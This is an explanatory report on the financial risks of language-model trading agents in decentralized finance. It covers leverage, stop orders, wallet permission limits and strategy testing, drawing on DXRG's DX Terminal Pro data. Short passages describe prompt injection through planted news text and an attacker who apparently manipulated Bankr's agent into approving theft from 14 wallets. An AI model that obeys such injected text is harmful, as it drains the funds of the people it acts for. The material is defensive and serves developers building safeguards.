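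| Volatility group | Daily volatility | Distance to liquidation at leverage 5 | Positions liquidated | Scaled leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calmest) | 1.5% | 13.0 standard deviations | 0.7% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 8.1 | 2.2% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 3.4% | 5.7 | 4.6% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4.6% | 4.3 | 3.9% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 6.0% | 3.3 | 3.6% | 2.1 |
| 6 (wildest) | 8.6% | 2.3 | 4.3% | 1.4 |

The liquidation rate was 0.7% in the calmest group, 4.6% in the third and 4.3% in the most volatile. The distance to liquidation at the median leverage can't fully explain these rates. In the calmest group that distance was 13 standard deviations, and a move that large should almost never happen. The positions liquidated in that group probably had much more leverage than the median, or volatility jumped after the agent opened them.

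Liquidations made up 3.2% of positions but 74% of gross losses. The median return on the other positions also fell as market volatility rose, from −8.5 basis points in the calmest group to −53.6 in the most volatile.

The last column keeps liquidation at least eight daily standard deviations away, with a cap of 5:

leverage = the smaller of 5 and 1 / (8 × daily volatility + maintenance margin)

The value of eight is illustrative, and an owner who wants more risk can lower it. For a real account, the developer has to replace the simulator's 0.4% with the exchange's margin. Hyperliquid requires 10% for an asset whose maximum leverage is 5. Under its formula, a purchase at that leverage is liquidated if the price falls by only 11.1%, which is 1.3 daily standard deviations in the most volatile group.

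Lower leverage reduces the loss only if the position shrinks as well. Suppose an agent backs a $5,000 position with $1,000. If the developer lowers the leverage to 1.4 by adding more backing, the position stays at $5,000 and a 30% fall costs $1,500. At the original leverage of 5, the loss would have stopped at about $1,000. The developer should instead keep the backing at $1,000 and cut the position to about $1,450. A fall of one daily standard deviation in the most volatile group then costs $124 instead of $429.

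This rule roughly divides by volatility, whereas the Kelly formula divides by volatility squared. With the same expected return, a 5.7-fold rise in volatility would cut the Kelly stake by a factor of 32. The two rules agree only if expected return rises in proportion to volatility, which is an optimistic assumption for a memecoin.

### How the owner's settings affected liquidations

In DXAP, leverage depended largely on the owners' settings. Each extra level on the risk slider added 0.425 to leverage, and when an owner named a figure in the strategy text, the agent followed it closely.

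If an owner leaves leverage unspecified, it evidently depends on the choice of model. For HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), researchers gave ten models $100,000 each and the same leverage settings, and had them trade currencies, precious metals and a stock index for six weeks without a prescribed strategy. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 used relatively high leverage and had larger drawdowns, while GPT-5.4 kept its exposure low. Six weeks is too short to rank the models as traders.

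DXAP's liquidations were also concentrated among agents that followed a momentum strategy (buying what has recently risen) and had the trading frequency slider at 5. These agents accounted for about 11% of positions but 128 of the 205 liquidations, or 62%. Nearly one in five of their positions were liquidated, compared with about 1.4% of all others. The 128 liquidations involved 70 agents, so a few reckless owners don't explain them. None of the 411 momentum positions with the slider below 5 were liquidated.

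Barton and colleagues conclude that the risk came from choices at setup rather than from a run of bad decisions later. The data fit that conclusion, but owners chose their own settings, and those who wanted constant momentum trading may also have asked for more leverage. The result still gives developers a practical reason to test combinations of settings before launch, because a momentum strategy and a high trading frequency might each look acceptable when tested separately.

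### Stating the risk without reducing it

DXRG tried to make agents more careful by requiring them to calculate and state their liquidation distance before opening a position. The agents complied in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, and those positions were the same size as the others. The simulator liquidated 5.8% of the positions with a stated distance and 1.2% of those without one. DXRG attributes the difference to agents doing the calculation mainly when they were already planning an aggressive trade, so stating the distance probably didn't cause the extra liquidations.

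Independent evidence shows a similar gap between what models write and what they stake. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, five runs each, with the goal of maximising the long-term growth rate of their money. Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking, but in 7 of the 25 runs the model wrote code for it and never used that code when placing bets, and in 9 it had no principled rule for stakes. In 6 runs the model lost all its money.

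In one of them, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly fraction, but repeated formatting errors kept it from calling the function. It ended up accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton.

Better sizing would have reduced these losses but not produced a profit. The models' predictions were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds, and the right stake on a bet with no advantage is zero. In one run, GPT-5.4 reached this conclusion and switched to penny bets, the smallest allowed. The models date from early 2026, and later ones may apply the formula more reliably.

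A developer can let the model choose the asset and the direction, and use ordinary code to calculate the size from the account balance, recent volatility and the asset's margin requirement. If the model proposes $5,000 and the limit is $1,450, the code reduces the order. A vault can also enforce a maximum trade size in case the developer's code fails.

### Stops and targets attached at entry

Trade size limits the loss from a given price move, and an exit rule limits how much of the move the agent is exposed to. Agents in DXAP often waited too long to close positions. Within 24 hours of opening, 43.2% of positions had been up at least 3%, but about half of those closed at a loss. No rule could have captured all of these gains, because the best price of the day is known only in hindsight.

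Barton and colleagues compared the agents' own exits with fixed stop and target orders, set at entry to close the position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. In paired comparisons, the fixed orders improved the result by 39.0 basis points per position (uncertainty interval 21.3 to 56.5). About 60% of the improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation. Excluding those positions, the improvement was 16.6 basis points (interval 2.1 to 30.8).

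The fleet would still have lost an average of 9.5 basis points per position under the best of the 16 exit rules DXRG tested, though the interval included zero. If a price has no trend, it reaches a target 4% away before a stop 2% away about one time in three. Two losses of 2% then cancel each gain of 4%, so on average the agent loses only its fees. At DXAP's rate of 5.5 basis points per side, opening and closing a position costs 11 basis points, close to the loss under the best rule. To break even, the agent would need the price to reach the target first 35.2% of the time, which requires some ability to predict prices.

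How easily a 2% stop triggers also depends on the market's volatility. In the calmest group, the stop is more than six hourly standard deviations away. In the most volatile group, it is just over one away, so ordinary price movements will often trigger it. When DXRG widened the stop on the most volatile quarter of positions, results worsened by 68.9 basis points. A wider stop allows a larger loss on a position of the same size, so a developer who widens the stop should shrink the position in proportion. To risk $100, for example, an agent can hold $5,000 with a 2% stop or $1,250 with an 8% stop. In both cases, the loss stays near $100 only if the stop fills near its trigger price.

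### When an exit fails

A stop order doesn't guarantee the price of the trade it triggers. Hyperliquid's *Take profit and stop loss orders (TP/SL)* gives the example of a stop order to sell that triggers at $10 and has a limit price, the lowest price at which it can sell, of $10. If the price jumps from $11 to $9, the order will probably stay unfilled at $10 while the loss grows. With a limit price of $8, it will probably fill between $8 and $9.

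A market stop on Hyperliquid allows 10% slippage by default. At that limit, the 2% stop on a $5,000 position fills 11.8% below the purchase price and loses $590 instead of $100. Stops and targets both trigger on the mark price, which combines Hyperliquid's order book with prices from other exchanges. The next available trade can be at a much worse price. Hyperliquid's *My TP/SL did not execute correctly* warns that an order triggered at a profitable price, such as a target, may therefore close at a loss.

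Cancelling a partly filled order can leave an agent's position without a stop. Hyperliquid places the exits attached to an entry order only once the whole order has filled, except when it cancels the order for lack of margin. If an agent orders 10 ETH with a stop attached, receives 6 ETH and cancels the rest, the stop is cancelled too and the 6 ETH are unprotected. A stop attached to the position, rather than to the order, covers the entire position by default.

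During one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions in DXAP had no protective order because the software had hit a limit on the number of triggers and could not retry. Barton and colleagues recommend combining the entry and protective orders into one operation, so that neither can succeed alone. Where an exchange doesn't support that, the software can check for the protective order as soon as the entry fills and close the position if there isn't one.

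Even a correctly placed stop works only if there are buyers. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) reports that on 10 October 2025, $2.1 billion of liquidations in 12 minutes overwhelmed thin order books on Hyperliquid. Forced sales at very poor prices left a shortfall of $304.5 million. An exchange can cover such shortfalls through auto-deleveraging, which means closing the positions of traders who are in profit. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that Hyperliquid partly or fully closed positions in many accounts within five minutes that day.

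Stops and targets do not control this kind of exit. It can be especially harmful to an agent that owns ETH and has hedged it with a short position. In a crash, the short is the profitable half, so the exchange may close it and leave the ETH unprotected.

### What simulated trades leave out

DXAP's simulator filled every order at the current price with no slippage. In a crash, a real stop order would fill at a worse price. If two-thirds of the positions with fixed exits ended at the stop, extra slippage averaging just under 60 basis points on those sales would cancel the 39-basis-point improvement.

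The margin rule biases the results in the other direction. Barton and colleagues estimate that their 0.4% margin liquidated positions about twice as late as Hyperliquid would have. Real liquidations would have been more frequent, which would make an early stop more valuable. Omitting hourly payments may also have understated the cost of holding a position.

These omissions make the 39 basis points a poor guide to what a real account would gain. Other studies often report even less. Xia and colleagues found that only 47 of 80 studies specified how their trades were executed. DXAP included some real trades, but they ranged from $14 to $2,000, too small to show much about slippage on larger orders.

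## Restricting what the agent's wallet can do

Ordinary code can calculate a sensible trade size, but the calculation protects the owner only if the agent can't bypass it. An instruction in the prompt doesn't guarantee that, because the model may misread it. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of agents that trade options, also points out that text an attacker plants in the agent's news or data enters the same prompt as the rule. A hard limit avoids both problems, but it has to act before the trade happens because nobody can reverse a settled trade.

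### Five checks on a proposed trade

Suppose the agent again proposes to spend 30,000 USDC on ETH. Five checks can stand between that proposal and the settled trade.

The format check confirms that the software can read the model's reply. In DX Terminal Pro, every reply had to contain exactly one action. The check catches a reply with two actions or no amount, but not one that gives 30,000 when 3,000 would have made sense. DXRG reports that 99.9% of submitted transactions settled successfully. That figure excludes replies that failed this check or the next one, so it doesn't measure how often the model proposed something unusable.

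The policy check compares the proposal with the owner's limits. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agent payments, runs eight checks in a fixed order, including the amount, the time of day, the blockchain and the balance that would remain. To enforce a daily cap, the software must also track spending. *AESP* deducts an amount from the budget as soon as the signing program returns a signature, even if the payment never reaches the blockchain, because the agent could still send it later. A program that counted only settled trades might approve five $5,000 trades in a row when only $5,000 of the day's budget was left.

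In *AESP*, a payment covered by several policies needs approval under only one of them. An owner who adds a $100 limit without deleting an older $5,000 limit therefore still has a $5,000 limit.

A policy check evaluates the transaction as proposed, but the contract may do something different. Simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the current chain and lists the changes in the wallet's balances. For the ETH purchase, it should show 30,000 USDC leaving and about 9.87 ETH arriving. If the contract would take the USDC and return nothing, the simulation shows that too.

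A basic simulation can still miss a permission that the trade leaves behind. Before an exchange contract can collect a user's tokens, the user usually has to approve an allowance, the maximum the contract may take. Any unused part remains after the trade. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) distinguishes a basic simulation, which checks only the intended payment, from a stricter one that also rejects leftover allowances. A purchase that spends 30,000 USDC but lets the contract take another million later would pass the basic simulation and fail the stricter one.

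The chain can also change between the simulation and the trade. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) proposes a check that is meant to hold despite such changes. It calculates the wallet's unexplained loss, which is the value that leaves minus the value that arrives and any payments to approved recipients. The loss must satisfy

unexplained loss ≤ s · (value leaving the wallet, excluding approved payments) + f

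where s is a percentage and f is a small fixed amount. With s at 2% and f at $5, the limit for the ETH purchase is $605. The 9.87 ETH is worth $29,610 at $3,000 each, so the loss is $390 and the trade passes. If the contract returned only 5 ETH, the loss would be $15,000 and the software would refuse to sign. A separate budget covers the whole session, so that a series of small losses can't add up indefinitely.

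The signing service is a separate program that holds the private key and signs only what has passed the earlier checks. Because the model has no access to the key, a manipulated model can't reveal it or skip a check. But the service will sign a bad trade if someone has taken over the software that approves trades, and a thief who copies the key can sign transactions without the service.

Of the five checks, only smart-contract rules still work in that situation, because the blockchain's validators enforce them. They are also the least flexible. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends putting hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, but notes that on-chain rules can be rigid, expensive and too public for some institutions. It recommends leaving questions of judgement, such as whether a trading partner is appropriate, to software outside the chain.

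A contract also enforces a badly written rule as strictly as a good one. A Consensys Diligence (2024) security audit of MetaMask's system for delegating control of an account pointed out that owners can easily give a delegate more power than they meant to, because they think in terms of broad intentions while the contracts that restrict the delegate work at a low technical level.

### The available permissions

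The main permissions are simple to state, and each leaves a gap that another has to cover.

| Permission | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed contracts and tokens | Only Uniswap swaps between ETH and USDC | The agent buys ETH just before it falls |
| Cap per trade | $5,000 | Many small losses add up |
| Daily cap | $50,000 of purchases and sales | The losses resume tomorrow |
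| Minimum output | At least 99.5% of the quoted amount | The quote itself was bad |
| Expiry | The agent's key stops working after 24 hours | A thief uses it within 24 hours |
| Separate roles | The trading key can't withdraw | The trading key can still trade badly |

Base's documentation gives the usual formula for the minimum output:

minimum = expected amount × (10,000 − tolerance in basis points) / 10,000

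A tolerance of 50 basis points gives the minimum of 9.82 ETH in the earlier example. Each trade should also have its own expiry time, since a signed order that waits an hour may go through at an outdated price. One of the checks in *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* rejects any request without a deadline.

Dividing a wallet's permissions between keys protects against the largest loss, the theft of all the funds. Ideally one key is for trading, another for withdrawals and a third for changing the settings, and the agent has only the first. The perpetuals exchange dYdX offers something similar. According to the dYdX Foundation, an institution can let a junior trader trade in chosen markets but not withdraw funds. With agent wallets on the TON blockchain, by contrast, the agent's key has complete control of its own wallet, though not of the owner's main one. Only the amount deposited limits the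 loss, so TON's documentation advises owners to put in only what they are prepared to risk.

### Programmable accounts and temporary keys

An ordinary Ethereum account can't apply these rules, so the owner needs an account that runs as a smart contract. ERC-4337 is a standard for such accounts (ERCs are published or draft standards for Ethereum applications). The agent signs a request, called a user operation, instead of a transaction. A service called a bundler collects requests and sends them together to a shared contract, the EntryPoint. The EntryPoint calls each account's code to validate its request, then carries out the requests.

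During validation, the account can apply any rules its owner has chosen. For example, it can accept a temporary key, often called a session key, that works only for swaps between ETH and USDC, only until midnight and only up to $50,000.

The EntryPoint validates every request in a batch before it carries out any of them. If the owner's order to freeze the agent and the agent's next purchase are in the same batch, both can pass validation, and the purchase then goes through even if the freeze takes effect first. Developers discussed this gap under *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* (2026). To prevent it, the account has to check the agent's permission again at the moment of the trade.

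Two newer proposals cover how an owner grants a temporary permission. *ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024) defines how one account delegates powers to another, and *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines how an application requests them. The application names an allowance and an expiry time, the wallet shows the request to the owner, and the owner approves or rejects it. The wallet may grant different amounts from those requested, so the application has to check the reply to see what was granted. Neither proposal specifies how the wallet must enforce the limits, so the owner still has to trust the wallet's code.

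Both are still drafts, but wallets already use them. MetaMask supports ERC-7715 permissions from version 13.23 and can grant them to a session account that holds no tokens of its own. TokenPocket offers them on BNB Chain and lists Ethereum as "coming soon".

*A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* examined 271 Ethereum proposals in August 2026. Its author discloses that they are developing a competing standard. None of the proposals standardised a way for an agent to create a second agent that automatically inherits its limits. One draft, ERC-8226, has an expiry time and caps per transaction and in total. With the reason codes planned for its rejections, an agent could tell an expired permission from a used-up budget. An agent that learns only that its trade failed may keep trying.

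*SoK* describes ERC-8004 as including spending limits, but AgentRel's *Ethereum Standards* describes it as an identity registry, and Xiong and colleagues treated it as one. Registering an agent in that registry does not restrict its wallet.

A more basic change, EIP-8141, would build programmable accounts into Ethereum itself, but it is further off. Four Pillars reports that in March 2026 developers listed it as "considered for inclusion" in a future upgrade, which does not commit them to including it. Ethereum's *frames-devnet-0 spec* scheduled the first test network for 24 September.

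### The DX Terminal Pro vault

DX Terminal Pro shows how separate roles work in practice. The agent's side of the system used an operator key to trade the money in each owner's vault. According to *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, this key could submit swaps on Uniswap. It could not withdraw funds, change the settings or strategies, transfer ownership or call any other contract. The owner could do most of those things.

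Someone who stole the operator key would therefore have had no direct way to take the money. They could still have drained the vault through the 2.3% fee by buying and selling repeatedly. They could also have moved a token's price, made the vault trade at the bad price and kept the difference.

Two settings determined how much the vault could lose this way. Owners could cap each trade at anywhere from 5% to 100% of the vault's available balance and set the slippage tolerance between 0.10% and 50%. At the highest settings, one swap could lose half the balance to slippage, compared with 0.005% plus the fee at the lowest. *Operating-Layer Controls* calls both settings backend constraints, though it takes their ranges from the contract's documentation. A limit enforced only by the backend would not have constrained a thief who had the key and could call the vault directly.

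An owner could also undo the separation of roles. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *dx-terminal-pro* (2026), an automated security audit, examined an add-on that let a general-purpose agent manage a vault. The add-on needed a raw private key that could withdraw ETH, and it could expose that key to other software on the same computer. An agent with the key had the owner's powers, so the vault's restrictions on the operator key no longer protected the owner from the agent.

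### A $100,000 vault

Suppose an owner puts $100,000 in a vault with a 5% cap per trade, a 1% slippage tolerance and a turnover cap of $50,000 a day, counting purchases and sales. To keep the arithmetic simple, both caps stay fixed in dollars.

The agent can trade $5,000 at a time, and slippage can take at most 1% of that, or $50. Ten such trades use up the daily cap. The worst slippage loss in a day is therefore

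$50,000 × 1% = $500

or 0.5% of the vault. The size of each trade drops out of the calculation. Without the turnover cap, an agent that traded every five minutes could make 288 trades a day and lose $14,400. Trading fees are extra. On $50,000 of turnover, a 0.3% fee costs $150 and DX Terminal Pro's 2.3% fee would have cost $1,150.

The $500 figure also assumes that the quote was fair. In a small pool with $50,000 of USDC, an agent making a $5,000 purchase pays 10% over the starting price, by the rule explained earlier. It receives tokens worth about $4,545 at the starting price and loses about $455. The slippage check doesn't catch this loss because the quote already includes the extra 10%. The developer can fix this by calculating the minimum from an independent price, such as an oracle's. The 1% then has to cover the pool's fee and the trade's effect on the price, as well as slippage.

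None of these limits protects the vault if the price falls after a purchase. The agent can put the whole $100,000 into ETH in two days. If ETH then falls by 30%, the vault loses $30,000, which is 30 times the most it could lose to slippage over those two days. The checks run only when the agent trades, so they can't stop this loss.

To limit that loss, the owner needs a cap on holdings, like the 30% limit in the mandate rewritten earlier. With that cap, the same fall costs $9,000. The agent might then buy more to get back to 30%, so the owner also needs the mandate's shutdown rule. An agent that borrows needs a limit on leverage as well.

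### When limits do harm

The turnover cap can also stop the agent from selling fast enough in a falling market. Suppose the vault is entirely in ETH, which falls by 20%, and the agent decides to sell. It can sell only $50,000 of the remaining $80,000 that day. If ETH falls by another 20% overnight, the unsold $30,000 loses $6,000, which is twelve times the daily slippage loss that the cap was meant to prevent.

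The developer can avoid most of this by capping purchases but not sales into USDC. The agent could then sell the $100,000 of ETH it started with, buy back $50,000 and sell that too. These trades total $200,000, the most it can trade in a day, so the worst slippage loss rises from $500 to $2,000 a day. Most owners should accept that in return for being able to leave the market at any time.

The slippage tolerance can also stop a sale. In a crash, the price may drop by more than 1% before the trade reaches a block, and the sale then reverts. Allowing 3% on sales makes this less likely but triples the possible slippage loss on each one.

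Lists of allowed contracts and tokens become outdated. When an exchange releases a new version, depositors may move their money there, and an agent that can use only the old pools gets worse prices as those pools empty. A token's issuer may also replace its contract, leaving the agent unable to trade the new token. Someone has to review the lists. Any change that gives the agent more freedom should need a person's approval, as it does in *AESP*, and should take effect after a delay.

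Missed trades are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the account as losses. If the software records every rejected proposal, the developer can later estimate what each would have earned after costs. A limit that mostly blocks profitable trades is probably too tight, though a few weeks of rejections is too small a sample to justify removing it.

### The $300 tip and the Bankr breach

In February 2026, developer Nik Pash gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash told it to make no mistakes. Strangers created a token named after Lobstar Wilde and gave the agent 5% of the supply, and the agent began tipping people who asked it for money. When one of them asked for 4 SOL, about $320, the agent sent all its tokens, roughly 52 million.

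Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explained the cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session had crashed because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash started a new session and had the agent read its old conversations. It relearned its habit of tipping but not that it already owned 52 million tokens. It bought about $300 worth for the tip, then checked its balance and mistook the whole balance for the purchase. Pash had suspected prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, but concluded that there had been no attack.

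Estimates of the loss vary. ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000, which matches the agent's own post about "a quarter million dollars". Pash put the figure at $450,000, and SolanaFloor at $441,000 at the time of the transfer. But the recipient reportedly sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, because there weren't enough buyers. The higher figures are reasonable estimates at quoted prices, while $40,000 is a better guide to what Pash could have got by selling everything quickly.

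A wallet-enforced cap of $500 per transfer would have stopped the payment at any of these valuations and still allowed the $300 tip. Most of the other checks would have been less useful. The payment was in the correct format, and a simulation would have shown the agent sending what it had asked to send. A list of approved recipients would have blocked the payment, but also every other tip to a stranger. The agent did read its balance from the blockchain, but misunderstood the result. The software should have compared the balances before and after the purchase.

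Bankr lets people trade by sending written instructions to an AI agent. On 19 May 2026 it announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its users' wallets, according to MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System*. The company paused transactions and promised to repay the stolen funds, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* puts the loss at about $150,000. The $440,000 in MetaTrader's article is the total in three addresses linked to the attacker, and some of it may have come from elsewhere.

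Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, thought the attacker had manipulated the agent into approving transactions. If so, a policy check with a transfer cap or a list of approved recipients could have reduced the loss. But Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets, since the attacker might have had the secret phrase that restores a wallet's keys. A thief with the keys can bypass all the company's checks, so only rules in the wallet's own contract would still apply.

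### How often the limits are missing

Wang and Saxena looked for limits of this kind in agents that trade options, mostly on shares. They searched GitHub, brokers' documentation and academic papers, and scored 26 systems. Of the 22 that could place orders, 10 enforced a limit outside the model before each trade.

Even that figure is probably too favourable, because it includes seven little-known projects that Wang and Saxena picked to show a range of designs, and six of those had a limit. Only 4 of the other 15 had one (three of the eight brokers' interfaces and one of the seven more popular open-source projects).

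Wang and Saxena worked from public code and documents, so they counted a safeguard as missing if its developer hadn't published it. They counted a documented safeguard as present even if users had switched it off. DeFi agents trade in a different market, often through vaults, which brokers don't have, so the proportions may not apply to them.

The study also shows that a cap on order size may do little to limit losses. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price until a certain date. The seller is paid upfront and must honour the deal. In one example, an agent sells an option that obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each, and buys another that lets it sell them at $95. It can lose at most $400. If a misleading article leads it to skip the second option as a waste of money, it can lose $9,900. The agent sells the same number of options in both cases, so a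 cap on that number that allows the first trade also allows the second. Thirteen of the 26 systems could take on positions with no maximum loss, and four of those had a cap on order size. Only 4 of the 22 that could place orders calculated the maximum loss and enforced a limit on it.

Some developers had written limits that had no effect. The broker Webull's interface included code to restrict the value and quantity of orders, but neither function that checked option orders used it. Developers can find such faults before launch by submitting a test order just above each limit and confirming that the system rejects it.

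## Testing whether a strategy works

An agent can stay within every limit on its wallet and still lose money. A developer can use five kinds of test to check whether the agent's strategy is likely to make a profit, from running it on past prices to trading with a little real money. The later tests are generally more realistic, but they take longer and cost more.

### From past prices to real money

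A backtest runs the strategy on past prices and adds up what it would have earned. It can cover years of trading in minutes, but the agent's trades don't move the recorded prices. If the agent buys ETH with 300,000 USDC, a simple backtest fills the order at the recorded $3,000, although the pool described earlier would have charged 10% more. It also leaves out the searchers who would have traded ahead of the order and the rivals who might have copied the strategy.

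The choice of data can also make a strategy look better than it is. A developer who tests on today's largest tokens leaves out the ones that have collapsed. Of the 80 studies that Xia and colleagues reviewed, 48 reported a safeguard against this error, and 50 reported splitting their data chronologically. Chronological order matters because neighbouring days resemble each other, so an agent tuned on Monday and Wednesday already has some information about Tuesday. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* describes an experiment with agents that ranked futures contracts. When Everesteer chose the validation days at random, the scores exceeded those in a private test by more than 0.2 in 26 of 28 runs, on a scale from −1 to 1. Testing in date order gave smaller gaps.

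Language models have a further advantage in backtests because their training data may include what happened. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* points out that a model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 already has information about how that month went. Removing the dates may not help if the model can identify the episode from the data. A backtest that starts after the model's training data ends avoids the problem, but usually leaves only a few months to test.

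The second test runs the whole strategy on a copy of the chain, the same kind of copy that a developer's software can use to simulate a single trade before signing it. The agent's trades move the price in the copied pool, so the test includes the cost of price impact, but nobody else is trading, including arbitrageurs and sandwich bots. After the agent spends 30,000 USDC on ETH, the copied pool's price stays at about 3,060, whereas real arbitrageurs would soon sell ETH into the pool and push the price back towards 3,000.

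This kind of test therefore shows whether trades execute properly, not whether they make money. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* reports an internal DXRG evaluation of how often models could construct a correct swap. A Claude model from May 2025 succeeded 87% of the time, and one from March 2026 succeeded 96% of the time. DXRG's checks and other software raised the success rate to 99.9%.

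A replay gives the agent situations saved from earlier trading, including the prices, balances and instructions, and records its decisions. It's good for comparing versions of an agent because each version gets the same situations. DXRG used replays to repair its prompts. But the agent's decisions don't affect the saved market. Each situation also starts from the original agent's holdings, so a replay can't show what a series of new decisions would do to an account.

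Paper trading, which simulates trades on live prices, removes hindsight because nobody knows the next price yet, but a month of results takes a month to collect. Simulated orders also never reach the market, so they don't move prices and nobody can trade against them. By contrast, all activity on the Hyperliquid exchange is public, as *Public Trader Identity* (2026) explains, so rivals can study an agent's real orders and adapt to its habits.

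An agent trading with a small amount of real money pays real fees and faces traders trying to profit from its mistakes, which is one reason Nof1 used real money in Alpha Arena. Small orders are still a poor guide to large ones. In the pool with 3,000,000 USDC, price impact costs about three cents on a 300 USDC purchase and $297 on a 30,000 USDC purchase, so making the order 100 times as large increases the cost of price impact almost 10,000 times. Sandwich bots may also ignore a small order because they would make so little from it. A developer can raise the stake in steps and, at each step, compare the prices the agent gets with the simulator's predictions.

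Testing one agent alone also doesn't show what happens when many similar agents trade together. In DX Terminal Pro's largest wave of selling, agents sold a token called POOPCOIN 438 times, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. An agent tested alone would have sold at a higher price, because no other agents would have pushed the price down. DXRG had seen similar rushes in an earlier play-money simulation with 36,651 agents, so a large simulation can reveal this problem before launch.

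### How long a record has to be

An agent can pass all five tests, make money for six months and still have no skill, because a strategy that picks trades at random will sometimes make money for that long.

The t-statistic measures how far an average return is from zero, compared with the error expected from chance. For an average yearly return of μ above cash and a volatility of σ, T years of data give

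t = μ / (σ/√T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

A strategy with no advantage would produce a t-statistic above 2 or below -2 about 5% of the time, so researchers often use 2 as the minimum. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which would please most investors, needs about four years to reach a t-statistic of 2. One with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years. Few DeFi markets stay the same for that long, so a strategy may stop working before there is enough data to confirm that it worked.

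The formula also assumes that the record includes a fair sample of bad outcomes. In a year without its one bad month, the leveraged agent described earlier earns exactly 5% every month, so its measured volatility is zero and its Sharpe ratio is infinite.

*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that, over two months of live trading, one agent had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 trading Tesla shares and another had 2.45 trading bitcoin. If those are annual ratios, the t-statistics are about 2.6 and 1.0. The Tesla result would be respectable for an agent chosen in advance, but it is the standout result from a competition with several agents, five language models and several assets. The paper presents the results as evidence of genuine reasoning, but two months is too short to support that.

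### Many attempts and one winner

A developer who tries many versions of a strategy is likely to find a lucky one. If 35 versions are all worthless and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95³⁵ ≈ 0.83

The usual correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of attempts. Each version then has to pass at the 0.14% level, which takes a t-statistic of about 3.2. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would need ten years of data instead of four.

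Real variants usually overlap, so the true figure is somewhat below 83%, but the danger remains. Barton and colleagues mention 35 nested definitions, one of which gave a result above zero, and treat that as what chance would produce. They advise researchers to choose the definition in advance or report all 35.

Checking the same test repeatedly as data comes in has a similar effect. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. One of DXRG's p-values went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as more data arrived. A researcher who stopped at the first figure would have reported a strong finding that later data weakened.

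To prevent this, the developer can fix the rules before looking at the test data. *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* (2026), a study of traders on Hyperliquid, did this in a way that outsiders can check. The researchers chose their settings using one part of the data, recorded them in a timestamped version of their code, and only then opened the sealed test data, once.

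### Trades on the same day

A short trading record can contain many trades but little evidence that the strategy works. If an agent buys ten tokens on a morning when the whole market rises by 8%, its ten winning trades all come from one successful bet on the market. The same problem can arise across agents. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of DX Terminal Pro's 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within an hour. The agents used the same model and saw the same market data, so their results that day are closer to one observation than to 1,544.

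A day-block bootstrap accounts for dependence between positions on the same day by resampling whole days. The software draws days at random from the record, allowing repeats, and calculates the average return. It does this thousands of times and uses the spread of the averages as the margin of error. Barton and colleagues found that treating every DXAP position as independent made the margins of error about 2.5 times too small. Because the margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, 6,400 closed positions contain about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

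Identical agents can also earn different amounts, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently and prices can change within minutes. When DXRG compared agents with the same prompt template, their results differed by about $3,500. In another test, it ran two identically configured agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, and one lost $88 while the other gained $21.

A developer should run several copies of the current agent and measure how much their results vary. If copies differ by $3,500, a new prompt that earns $2,000 more than the old one may be no better. It also helps to run the old and new versions at the same time, so that general market moves affect both. If their returns have a correlation of 0.9, this comparison needs about a tenth as much data as testing them in separate periods.

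### What the DXRG agents earned

DXAP's agents had realised losses of $217,000, mostly in simulated dollars, between 8 June and 26 July 2026, at a uniform fee of 5.5 basis points per side. Without fees, they would still have lost $148,000, so about two-thirds of the loss came from the trades themselves. No user was in profit on 12 July.

Barton and colleagues also compared the agents with 1,961 Hyperliquid traders with $1,000 to $100,000 in their accounts. The agents made money on 41% of their completed trades and the traders on 50%. This comparison covers only four days in August and 353 agent trades. If the correction for same-day trades applies here too, the nine-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The traders also came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful accounts. The seven-week loss is better evidence that the agents traded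 badly.

DXRG looked for an advantage in many places and found none it could measure:

- A collection of 77,000 candidate trading signals picked winners half the time.
- Recommendations from a separate research agent had no measurable value in 120 cases.
- An agent's rank in one period said almost nothing about its rank in the next (a correlation of 0.018).
- Barton and colleagues grouped agents by strategy, prompt template and cohort, and none of the 23 groups had a return reliably above zero.

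DXRG had earlier claimed that two groups were profitable. It withdrew both claims after checking which days each group had traded on.

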